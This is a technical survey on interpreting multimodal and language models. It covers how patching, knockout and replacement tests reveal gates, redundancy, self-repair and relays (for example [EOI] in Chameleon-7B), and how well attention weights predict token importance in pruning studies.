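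*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time generally cannot establish whether the contributions add up, and proposes running all four combinations. In the table above, changing [EOI] has an effect of 10 points in both rows, so the difference between the two effects is zero. In the paper's tests on pairs of attention heads in the small language model GPT-2, changing one head typically altered the other's effect by only 2.62%, though the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. Adding contributions is a good approximation there, but [EOI] and a thousand image tokens could interact more strongly.

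Emu3 seems to be a case of control with a partial bypass. Patching [EOI] usually changes which animal the model favours, but blocking [EOI] leaves most of the model's ImageNet overlap intact. In Chameleon-7B, patching shows that [EOI] passes on the animal's identity, but the evidence that other routes are inadequate comes from the knockout.

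## Reading the results: relays, redundancy, repair and damage without lost information

Blocking a token and replacing its content can give conflicting results for the same token. Blocking may hurt the model's performance without removing any information. It may also leave performance unchanged because the model has another route for the information, which it might not use until the first is blocked. An experimenter has to compare several tests to tell these cases apart.

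### Damage without lost information

In the earlier example of a constant token, token A has the value vector (0, 2) on every input and receives 0.8 of the attention. Token B receives the other 0.2, and its value is (1, 0) for a flamingo and (−1, 0) for an owl.

| Intervention on token A | Output for the flamingo | Output for the owl |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 1.6) | (−0.2, 1.6) |
| Mask before the softmax | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
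| Zero the weight after the softmax | (0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |
| Insert A's value from another picture | (0.2, 1.6) | (−0.2, 1.6) |

Masking A gives all the attention to B. The first coordinate, the only one that distinguishes the animals, becomes five times as large, so the species is easier to decode. But suppose a later layer names an animal only if the second coordinate is above 1, a condition that always held during training. With A masked, the second coordinate is no longer above 1, so the model names no animal and its score falls as far as if A had carried the species.

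Replacing A's content reveals the mistake. A has the same value for an owl as for a flamingo, so inserting the owl value changes nothing. Inserting A's average value over many pictures also changes nothing. Inserting B's average over equal numbers of flamingos and owls removes the species information, because that average is (0, 0).

Something similar happens in real models. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) set the vectors of all image tokens to zero in four models, including Chameleon-7B. Zeroing the vectors once and letting the later layers compute new ones from there lowered accuracy by up to 35 percentage points more than zeroing them again after every layer. Repeated zeroing removes at least as much information, so the extra loss must come from how the model processes abnormal vectors. The gap was smaller with every nonzero replacement tested.

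The last image token in Chameleon-7B may be a case of such damage. Replacing the token's content would settle the question, but Serra and colleagues did not test this.

An average vector could also help explain why blocking [EOI] itself lowered Chameleon-7B's MS-COCO score from 0.48 to 0.04. If replacing the [EOI] vector with its average over many photographs gave a score of 0.14, roughly 0.34 of the drop would come from losing information about the particular photograph and 0.10 from losing whatever [EOI] supplies for every photograph.

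### Redundancy

In a variant of this example, B shares its role with a second token, C. Both tokens have the same value, and each receives 0.1 of the attention. The model answers "flamingo" if the first coordinate is positive and "owl" if it is negative.

| Intervention on a flamingo picture | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 1.6) | flamingo |
| Zero the weight on B | (0.1, 1.6) | flamingo |
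| Zero the weight on C | (0.1, 1.6) | flamingo |
| Zero both weights | (0, 1.6) | undecided |
| Give B its owl value | (0, 1.6) | undecided |
| Give both their owl values | (−0.2, 1.6) | owl |

Blocking one token at a time would suggest that neither carries the species. Replacing one is a more sensitive test here because it makes the two copies contradict each other, while blocking one leaves the other unopposed. But if ten tokens shared the 0.2 equally, replacing one would only lower the first coordinate to 0.16.

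A joint block reveals the redundancy, but Chameleon's 1,024 image tokens and [EOI] form 524,800 pairs, too many to test in practice. The complementary block avoids testing every pair. In Janus, for example, it shows that [EOI] does not adequately duplicate what the image tokens supply.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, measured a case of partial redundancy. They showed three vision-language models a picture and asked whether a request was safe. Some requests came in pairs that differed by one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" the railing at a cliff edge. They measured the verdict gap, which is the difference in the log-odds of "Yes, safe" between the two versions.

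Stopping the final token from attending to the changed word left at least 92% of the gap. Stopping it from attending to the text after that word, in the layers where this mattered most, left 18 to 51%. Blocking both left 12 to 20%. The direct link to the word carries part of the verdict when the other route is closed, even though blocking that link alone has little effect.

Redundancy also depends on the layer. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models photographs that were blurred, noisy or too dark. They chose questions that a model answered correctly only with the clean photograph, then copied vectors from the clean run into the degraded one. In early layers, restoring the image tokens brought back nearly all the correct answers, while restoring the text tokens brought back almost none.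 In late layers, the result was reversed.

In a band of layers in between, either group alone is enough for about half of the answers or more. The band runs from about layer 8.7 to layer 10.0 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, and from 22.0 to 26.4 in Gemma 4 12B, which has 48. The researchers estimated the fractional layer numbers by interpolation. An experimenter who ruined only the image tokens in that band would underestimate how much the model had depended on them a few layers earlier.

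The image tokens are also redundant among themselves. Restoring about 11 well-chosen tokens out of 576, just before LLaVA's language model, brought back half of the answers that restoring all of them did. About 127 randomly chosen tokens did equally well, although a random set of that size contains only two or three of the best 11 on average. Much of the evidence must therefore be available from several tokens, so blocking any one of them would reveal little.

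### Repair

A redundant copy contributes to the output whether or not anyone intervenes, while in self-repair a later part of the model changes its behavior because an earlier part is missing. Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, where "backup" attention heads took over copying a name when the heads that normally did it were removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every other layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer (its score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities). In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than usual after an earlier one's output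 was replaced. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers who found the backup heads had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

Part of that 70% comes from feed-forward layers that normally push the answer's logit down, and push it down less when the answer has less support. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This counts as a repair of 0.7x, but no other component has supplied the missing information.

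Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in several language models and measured

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit without going through later layers. If the head added 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes removing the head improved the prediction.

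Part of the repair was a side effect of normalization. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before computing the logits. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Masking a token before the softmax similarly increases the attention weights of the other tokens.

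These studies removed heads and layers rather than tokens, so their percentages do not apply to a suspected gate, but the same problem of interpretation does. Blocking attention to a token may do little harm because the token never mattered, because another token carried the same information all along, or because the model adapted. An experimenter can distinguish the last two by recording what the other routes contribute with and without the block. If their contributions grow, the model is compensating. Zeroing the token's attention weight after the softmax is better for this test than masking the token beforehand, because masking automatically raises the weights on other tokens and so enlarges their contributions.

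Repair normally makes a channel look less important than it is, so it casts no doubt on the finding that blocking [EOI] ruins Chameleon's captions, even if Chameleon partly compensates for the block.

#### Does a repaired channel count as a gate?

A token does not meet the definition of a gate if the repair is good enough. The receiving tokens then have an adequate route around it, even if that route carries nothing until someone blocks the route through the token.

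A repaired channel is better called the usual channel than a gate, because the model normally uses the token but has an adequate alternative when it is blocked. Replacing the token's content tests whether the model normally uses it, and blocking the token tests whether the model has an adequate alternative. The fallback may operate only in experiments, with all the information still passing through the token during normal use. Anyone who wants to monitor or edit what the model takes from a picture will care more about normal use than about what the model could do under a block. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for an output lies with the component that produces it in the intact network or with those that compensate.

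If the repair is partial, the conclusion depends on how much recovery counts as adequate. A fallback that works with masking but fails with zeroing may depend on the attention weights that masking enlarges, so it would be weak evidence of a bypass in the unmodified model.

Bhutani and colleagues use "repair" differently, to mean putting clean vectors back into a degraded run. Their repair limit is the layer after which restoring all the image tokens recovers less than half of what it recovers at the start. It falls near layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 26 in Gemma 4 12B. In the five models where they checked, a probe could still read the answer from the image tokens after that layer, but restoring those tokens no longer changed the model's output. Even where restoration works, it does not show that the image tokens are a gate, because, like any patch, it leaves the other routes open.

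### Relays

When image information reaches the last token through the text in between, blocking the last token's attention to the image has little effect, even though the answer depends entirely on the image.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found an early example in InternVL2-76B, which they asked to describe 80 photographs. They scored each description from 0 to 1 by how well the objects it mentioned matched those in the model's normal description. The scoring was imprecise, so even blocking attention harmlessly gave only about 0.8. When the words of the description could not attend to the image, the score was 0.4, so the words of the request, "describe the image", must have passed on a good deal of information about it. When the description could attend to the image but the request could not, the score was 0. The request was therefore a necessary relay, but it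 could not fully replace direct access to the image.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found a clearer relay for safety verdicts. In their image pairs, the request stays the same but a small region of the picture changes, for example the colour of a traffic light when the question is whether to cross. They measured how much of the verdict gap remained under each block, using the pairs that the models judged correctly.

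| Blocked connection | Verdict gap that remained |
|---|---|
| Final token to all image tokens | at least 92% |
| Text after the image to all image tokens | 24–56% |
| Final token to the text after the image | 32–73% |

The 92% held even when the block was applied in every layer. Replacing vectors gave results that agree with the knockout. Copying the vectors of the text after the image from the safe run into the unsafe run, at the best layer, restored 59 to 94% of the safe verdict on average. That text is the same in both runs, so its vectors can differ only in what they have taken from the image.

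The models' mistakes are further evidence. In 59 cases, a model judged both pictures safe but answered a plain question about the hazard correctly. The image tokens in the changed region represented the hazard as strongly as in the pairs the model judged correctly, but the text after the image moved only 9 to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as it did in those pairs. When the model answered the plain question, the corresponding shift was 75 to 85%. The final token could still attend to the image in all these cases, so if the direct route were adequate, the verdict should have been correct. The same text can therefore pass on a fact for one question but not for another.

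#### A direct link that the model uses but does not need

A block can be harmless even when the model does not normally use a relay. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compared knockout with replacement in Qwen3-VL-4B. The model had to name an object, say where it was relative to another object, or say where it was in the picture. In the replacement test, the text tokens got their vectors from a run with a different picture, so the text and image tokens supported different answers. The table gives the changes in accuracy for natural photographs, in percentage points.

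| Task | Answers that followed the text tokens | Final token cannot attend to image | Text tokens cannot attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position in the picture | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When the model names an object, its answer follows the image tokens in 96.7% of cases, so it evidently uses the direct link between those tokens and the final token. The link appears not to matter in the knockout of the final token because the model falls back on the text when the link is blocked.

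To check that the text tokens held enough information to name the objects, the researchers gave the model an image of random noise and inserted text vectors from an unblocked run with the real photograph. The model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly, so the text tokens had collected the information even though nothing was blocked.

The case is therefore partly one of redundancy. It also looks like repair, because the final token seems to use the text only once the direct link is gone. However, the researchers masked attention before the softmax, which automatically increases the weight on the text tokens. They also measured answers and probabilities, which can hide a small contribution from the text when the image dominates. Repeating the block by zeroing the weights after the softmax, and measuring log-odds, would show how much the model's behaviour actually changes.

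The usual route also depended on the prompt and the pictures. The model relied more on the text tokens to name an object when the prompt listed the possible answers. To identify an object's position, it used the direct route for pictures of simple coloured shapes and the text tokens for natural photographs. A token that looks like a gate with one prompt may therefore be a backup with another.

Information can also pass through relay tokens that the experimenter did not block. For relative position, stopping the final token from attending to the text lowered the score by only 1.5 points, although the replacement test shows that the answer depends on that text. Salazar and colleagues note that they left the prompt's special tokens out of the block, and these could have passed the information on. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues counted such tokens as part of the text after the image, which may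 be one reason their block of the same link did more harm.

#### A relay for one word may not serve the next

*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* measured the layer by which the prompt's text has received enough information from the image. The researchers ran a model on one picture up to a chosen layer, replaced the image tokens' vectors with those from another picture, and checked how much of the difference between the two answers remained. In Qwen3.5-4B, two layers accounted for 71% of the transfer. Deleting the image tokens at layer 16 of 32 or later preserved at least 95% of the difference in a short answer.

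When the same model wrote out its reasoning on mathematical questions, deleting the image tokens at that layer lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Keeping the tokens readable but no longer updating them recovered 97% of the loss. The reasoning tokens still attended to the image in late layers. The prompt's text was thus an adequate relay for the first word of the answer but not for a chain of reasoning.

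[EOI] in Chameleon is also a relay, since it collects information from the image tokens and passes it to the text. It differs from the relays in these other models because it is a single token rather than a stretch of text, and because information about an animal's species has no other adequate route to the text.

### Dependence that training can undo

Self-repair happens within one run of the model, with its weights fixed. Further training can change the weights so that the model relies on routes it hardly used before.

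Serra and colleagues tried this with Chameleon-7B and Emu3. They fine-tuned each model without access to [EOI] on 15,000 examples, half of them instructions about images and half questions from VQAv2. They trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, and made one pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 117 updates. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models with access to [EOI]. During training, they tested the models on 2,000 examples from MS-COCO and VQAv2, both with and without access to [EOI].

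At first, blocking [EOI] lowered scores sharply, especially for captions. As the masked training went on, the scores without [EOI] rose to near-normal levels. The scores with [EOI] available stayed about the same throughout, so the model learned the new route without losing performance. Models given ordinary fine-tuning instead still depended on [EOI], so the masking must have caused the recovery, not the extra training on images.

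The experiment is consistent with the earlier evidence for a gate in Chameleon. It shows that after a fairly short training run, the text could get enough information from the image tokens, which it could not use adequately before. Whether a network has a gate depends on how it was trained, so anyone who fine-tunes the network has to test for the gate again.

Serra and colleagues attribute the narrow gate to three factors: training from scratch on images and text, having to generate both, and an image encoder that captures local detail. They call the gate a "structural consequence" of such training. But masked fine-tuning removed the model's dependence on the gate without changing the architecture or the image encoder. These factors may therefore make a gate likely to form, but they don't guarantee that it will remain.

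When [EOI] is available, the retrained models may still take most of the information from it and use the image tokens only as a fallback, or they may always use both. Replacing the content of [EOI] in these models would help to show which. In either case, [EOI] would no longer be a gate for tasks on which the model does about as well without it.

### From patterns of results to verdicts

The table lists the patterns an experimenter is likely to see. Unless otherwise noted, the block on the candidate and the complementary block cover all the receiving tokens, and the replacement is made at a layer where the candidate already holds the information and the text has not yet received it. The experimenter should decide how large a drop counts as "great harm" before running the tests. The amount of attention the candidate receives does not settle any verdict, and a high value is compatible with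 all of them.

| Attention received | Probe | Block the candidate | Complementary block | Replace the content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually high | High | Great harm | Little harm | Answer follows the donor | Gate for this information, such as [EOI] in Chameleon for an animal's species |
| High or low | High | Clear harm | Clear harm | Answer often follows the donor | Important channel with a partial bypass, such as [EOI] in Emu3 |
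| High | Near zero | Little harm | Great harm | No change | Passes on nothing the task needs, which is probably true of the 32nd image token in Chameleon-7B |
| High | Near zero | Clear harm | Great harm | No change | Damage without lost information, possibly the last image token in Chameleon-7B |
| High or low | High | Little harm | Great harm | No change | Holds information that the model does not use, such as [EOI] in Janus |
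| High or low | High | Little harm | Little harm | Small or partial change | Probably a redundant copy; a joint block should do great harm |
| High or low | High | Little harm | Little harm | Answer follows the donor | Usual channel with an adequate fallback, so not a gate, such as the direct link when Qwen3-VL-4B names an object |
| High or low | High | Little harm when the block covers only the final token | Not yet informative | Answer follows the donor in early layers | No verdict yet, because a relay is possible; extend the block to all later tokens |

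## How well high attention predicts importance

High attention could still be a useful screen for gates if the tokens that matter usually receive a lot of it. Selecting some tokens that do not matter wastes a few tests, but leaving out tokens that do matter is worse because nobody will test them.

### The case for using attention

Attention is the only direct route from one position to another, so a token passes nothing directly to a token that gives it a weight of zero. Small weights also limit the transfer, since a token with a weight of 0.001 would need a value vector 100 times as long as usual to add as much as an ordinary token with a weight of 0.1. Low attention is therefore fairly good evidence that a token passes on little directly, while high attention is weaker evidence that a token passes on a lot.

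A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word, and this store takes up more memory as the text grows. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV shrink it by keeping the tokens that have accumulated the most attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026) point out in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that this assumes a token's attention mass tracks its effect on later predictions.

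A rule for choosing which tokens to delete from memory can work well and still miss a gate. Suppose that 100 tokens follow token A, and only one of them, token B, attends to A, with a weight of 0.9. All the others then attend to B. A's average attention over the 100 tokens is only 0.009, so the rule discards A. The model loses nothing by this once B has attended to A, but A was still a gate if B could get the information only from A.

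### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about what attention weights reveal in text classifiers, most of which were recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace took trained models and searched for alternative attention weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged:

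maximise JSD(α, α̂) subject to TVD(ŷ(α), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ ε

Here α̂ is the model's own weights, α is the alternative weights and ŷ is the predicted probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero if two sets of weights are identical and largest if they fall on entirely different words. The total variation distance (TVD) is 1 minus the similarity score from the [EOI] patching experiment. For many texts, Jain and Wallace found very different weights that gave essentially the same prediction. They argued that these alternatives were equally plausible explanations of the output.

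Serrano and Smith compared attention with importance measures based on gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. According to a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, the correlation was weak, and removing highly attended tokens often had little effect.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that the search for alternative attention weights had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. The search had also found a separate set of weights for each text, so no single model might be able to produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to match the original model's predictions on every text while attending as differently as possible.

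*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that this test restricts the second model too much, because having to repeat the first model's mistakes pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used the method and found different attention weights for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. How replaceable the weights are seems to depend on the task.

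Attended words may still be important even if their attention weights can be changed without affecting the output. If two words have the same value vector, shifting a weight of 0.9 from one to the other leaves the output unchanged, even if both words hold the information the model needs. Recurrent networks make this more likely because they mix the contents of neighbouring words before the attention layer.

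### Blocking the most attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 generates a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Its image tokens and prompt tokens can attend to each other. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified the token that received the most attention in each head at each step and masked it before the softmax. In layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, the top token received about 9.5% of the attention. They ran the model on 553 prompts with and without the mask, using the same starting noise for both.

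Blocking the top token in layer 12 changed CLIP-T, a score for how well a picture matches its prompt, by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007). The normal score is about 0.33, and Wu and Summa treat changes below 0.002 as negligible. Blocking the top token in layers 6, 12 and 18 together changed the score by +0.0009. Scores from HPS-v2, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, did not change significantly in either case.

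The pictures themselves did change. Wu and Summa ran a separate test on 64 prompts to find out whether blocking any token would have this effect. It used a harsher block, with the same token blocked in every head instead of the token each head attended to most. They measured the change with LPIPS, which is 0 for identical pictures and rises as the pictures look less alike.

| Tokens blocked in layer 12 | Most attended | Random | Ratio |
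|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 | 4.2 |

Attention thus predicted well which tokens would change the image, but it was a poor guide to which ones the model needed in order to follow the prompt.

Blocking more tokens did some harm. Blocking the top five tokens in each head lowered HPS-v2 by 0.002 on the 553 prompts, a small but significant drop. On the 64 prompts, blocking the ten most attended tokens lowered it by 0.005 more than blocking ten random ones, and with 50 tokens the difference was 0.020. CLIP-T did not change significantly even with 50 tokens blocked, but the confidence interval ran from −0.008 to +0.004, so the test was too small to rule out a loss larger than the 0.002 that Wu and Summa consider negligible.

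The prompt's content could also have reached the picture through heads, layers or tokens that the experiment did not block. The experiment covered at most three layers, and in the 553-prompt test a token blocked in one head was often still available to the others. Nearly all the blocked tokens belonged to the prompt, but Wu and Summa did not establish whether they were meaningful words or padding.

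### Endpoint tokens in a robot-control model

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* examines extra attention that has nothing to do with content. The robot-control model π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, with one token for each, carries out the first five, then plans again. Other researchers had noticed that the first and last action tokens receive extra attention, and used this to decide how many of the planned actions to carry out. On average, the two tokens together get 5.4% of the attention that goes to action tokens, slightly more than the 4.0% they would get from an even split.

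The excess comes from positional encoding. The model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score reflects distance as well as content. When the researchers switched off this rotation in the first layer, the endpoints' share fell to an even share, 4.0%. When they instead assigned the extreme positions to the two middle tokens, the excess moved to those tokens.

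In layer 12, removing the layer's own rotation was not enough, because rotations in earlier layers had already shaped the vectors. Also removing the action tokens' rotations from the earlier layers brought the share back to 4.0% early and midway through denoising, but only to about 6% in the last step.

To see what the endpoints do, the researchers compared 250 simulated episodes of household tasks with unmodified runs from the same starting conditions. The robot succeeded in 45.2% of the unmodified runs. The replacement value directions came from another run of the same task.

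| Edit in every layer | Action tokens | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention | First and last | +3.2 |
| Set values to zero | First and last | +2.8 |
| Replace value directions | First and last | −3.6, −7.2 and −3.2 with three donors |
| Replace value directions | Third and fourth | −28.4 |
| Replace value directions | Third and fifth | −25.2 |

The confidence intervals for the two positive changes include zero, and two runs of the same unmodified policy disagree on 7 to 11% of episodes. This noise is far too small to explain the difference between endpoints and interior tokens. The comparison is unfair, though, because the robot carries out the third, fourth and fifth actions but never the last one. A mistake in an action the robot performs is bound to do more harm than a mistake in one it discards. Comparing only tokens whose actions are carried out would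 show more clearly how poorly the extra attention predicts importance.

In many layers, the BOS marker at the start of the input receives the most attention. In one early layer it receives 78% of the attention, and its value vector is less than an eighth as long as that of a typical language token. Setting this vector to zero raised the number of successes from 107 to 140 out of 250. In a second run the gain was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 11.8, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. High attention did identify a token that strongly influenced the robot's movements, but the influence was harmful, and the replacement test described earlier shows that the token carried almost no information about the scene.

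### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya increased attention to tokens they expected to be useful, rather than blocking it. They hypothesized that function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, help a language model carry context across a sentence. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of all function words before the softmax, in every head and layer. Adding 2 raised attention to function words five tokens back by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

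| Model | Effect on the prediction measure |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances and 1.5 worse at longer ones, roughly zero overall |

The lack of a consistent gain suggests that extra attention does not make a token more useful, but the study has several weaknesses. The researchers checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds and do not clearly define what the percentage points measure. The design also increases attention to useful and useless function words alike, at the expense of all other words, so a gain from some tokens could have cancelled a loss from others.

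Another test measured how well models recalled a name from a text that also contained three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above all the distractors in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya report that attention at that distance was 82% lower than at five tokens in OPT and 90% lower in LLaMA, so the model that kept more of its attention also recalled the name more often. They nevertheless present the result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Two models are too few to show whether attention predicts recall.

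### Removing tokens in order of attention

A more systematic test is to rank all the tokens, remove some from the top or bottom of the list, and see how much the model suffers. If the ranking is good, removing the top tokens should do a lot of harm and removing the bottom ones very little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four rankings in this way:

- attention weight
- attention weight times the length of the value vector
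- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the size of the contribution weight, which also takes direction into account

The researchers averaged each token's score over the tokens that could attend to it, and removed tokens by setting their value vectors to zero. They tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and educational web text. Overall, raw attention gave the worst ranking and contribution weights gave the best. In Llama-3.1-8B, using contribution weights also let the researchers remove more tokens before accuracy fell on reading and reasoning tests.

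These results leave out attention sinks, because the researchers did not remove any token whose vector was nearly parallel to that of the BOS marker. When they allowed these tokens to be removed, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone see this as a flaw in attention, since it ranks meaningless tokens as the most critical. By the standard of the test, however, a ranking is good if it puts the most damaging removals first.

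The disagreement is about what "important" means. High attention predicted very well which tokens the model fails without, but some of the tokens with the most attention were among the least informative about the text. An information gate has to carry information about the input, so it makes sense to exclude sinks that are the same for every input. Excluding tokens based on attention alone would be a mistake, because it could also remove a token like Chameleon's [EOI].

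*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) illustrates the risk of missing important tokens when relying on attention. It studies a small transformer trained on a number theory problem, with input positions that correspond to whole numbers. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention, but activation patching ranked position 31 first in importance and 13 second, and 11 was not in the top ten. Positions 9, 25, 26 and 31 were all in the top ten but received almost no attention.

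The paper's table lists attention for only one head, so position 31 may receive more attention from other heads. The attention weights correctly indicated that prime positions generally matter, but not which primes mattered most. Anyone who tested only the two most attended positions would have missed the one with the largest effect.

### Attention-based and random pruning

An image can take up thousands of tokens, so engineers often delete some of the tokens to save computation. Many pruning methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention. Comparing these methods with random deletion shows how well attention predicts which tokens matter.

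In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest evidence that high attention predicts importance. They ranked the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B by their strongest attention link to any text token, averaged over layers. Blocking attention between the text and the top 10% of image tokens more than halved the model's score on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in pictures, while blocking it for the bottom 90% had little effect.

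The paper is ambiguous about the direction of this attention, but image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them, so the measure must mainly reflect attention that the image tokens receive. The top 10% could include sinks, whose removal can do damage without removing information. The result for the bottom 90% avoids this problem, but the remaining image tokens could still attend to the ones hidden from the text and could have passed on their content.

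There was also no comparison with a random 10%, which might have done nearly as well. In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the same model kept 95.0% of its performance after losing a random 75% of its image tokens, and 89.1% after losing a random 87.5%. On nearly two thirds of the benchmarks, random deletion and simple averaging of neighbouring tokens beat more elaborate methods, including FastV, which ranks image tokens by the attention they receive in an early layer.

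Attention does better when very few tokens remain. In *RI-Prune*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about several pictures at once and kept only 4.6% of the image tokens. The last column shows how much each method recovered of the accuracy lost under random pruning.

| How the method chooses tokens | Average accuracy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| (no pruning) | 63.1% | – |
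| At random | 40.1% | 0% |
| Attention in the language model (FastV) | 44.9% | 21% |
| Attention in the image encoder (VisionZip) | 46.8% | 29% |
| Variety, without attention (DivPrune) | 48.4% | 36% |
| Relevance and variety, without attention (RI-Prune) | 50.7% | 46% |

Attention predicted importance clearly better than chance here, but two methods that didn't use it, one of them the researchers' own, did better. With several pictures, attention was also higher on the first and last than on those in the middle, which would make it a worse predictor than it is for a single picture.

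Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of individual tokens. They either deleted one image token and kept all the others, or restored one token to an input in which they had set all the others to zero. By both measures, the tokens that FastV and VisionZip kept were only slightly more useful than random ones. Deleting one token at a time underestimates the usefulness of tokens that have duplicates, but restoring a single token avoids this problem.

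The attention ranking is more useful at some depths than at others. Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, found that text-to-image attention was a good guide for pruning in the middle layers of the language model, whereas sinks distorted attention in the image encoder. *When Text Matters* (2026) also recommends using text-to-image attention midway through the model. In late layers, the choice of which tokens to prune hardly matters. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025), no method tested on Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat random pruning from layer 21 onwards on one benchmark and from layer 24 on another. By then, most of the information the model needs has probably moved from the image tokens to the text tokens.

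*Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a bias towards image tokens near the end of the sequence, and spurious attention to padding, which has no content. Correcting for both made attention a more reliable guide to which tokens to prune. This suggests that raw attention mixes useful information about content with unrelated effects of position and sinks.

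### Important tokens that are not gates

Good pruning results show that a set of tokens is sufficient for a task, but they do not identify gates, because a different set may work just as well. In *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026), methods based on attention and methods based on variety reached similar accuracy even though the tokens they kept overlapped very little. This suggests that most of the tokens in either set are replaceable.

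The intervention studies mostly measure importance by whether changing a token changes the output, which is not enough to make the token a gate. The BOS marker in π0.5 affects the robot's success but contains no information about the scene. The third and fourth action tokens matter a great deal, but they represent movements the robot carries out, and the experiment did not test whether other tokens depend on them for information.

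An average score can also hide the loss of a gate. If pruning discarded the only token that carries the number of objects in a picture, the model could no longer count them, but its score would barely change on a benchmark with few counting questions.

Ranking tokens by attention is a reasonable way to start looking for gates. In Chameleon-7B, the ranking yields [EOI] along with the last image token and the 32nd. The model turns out not to need the latter two, so finding the gate means testing only two extra tokens. Listing the largest single weights as well would catch token A from the memory example, which averaged only 0.009 but received 0.9 from token B.
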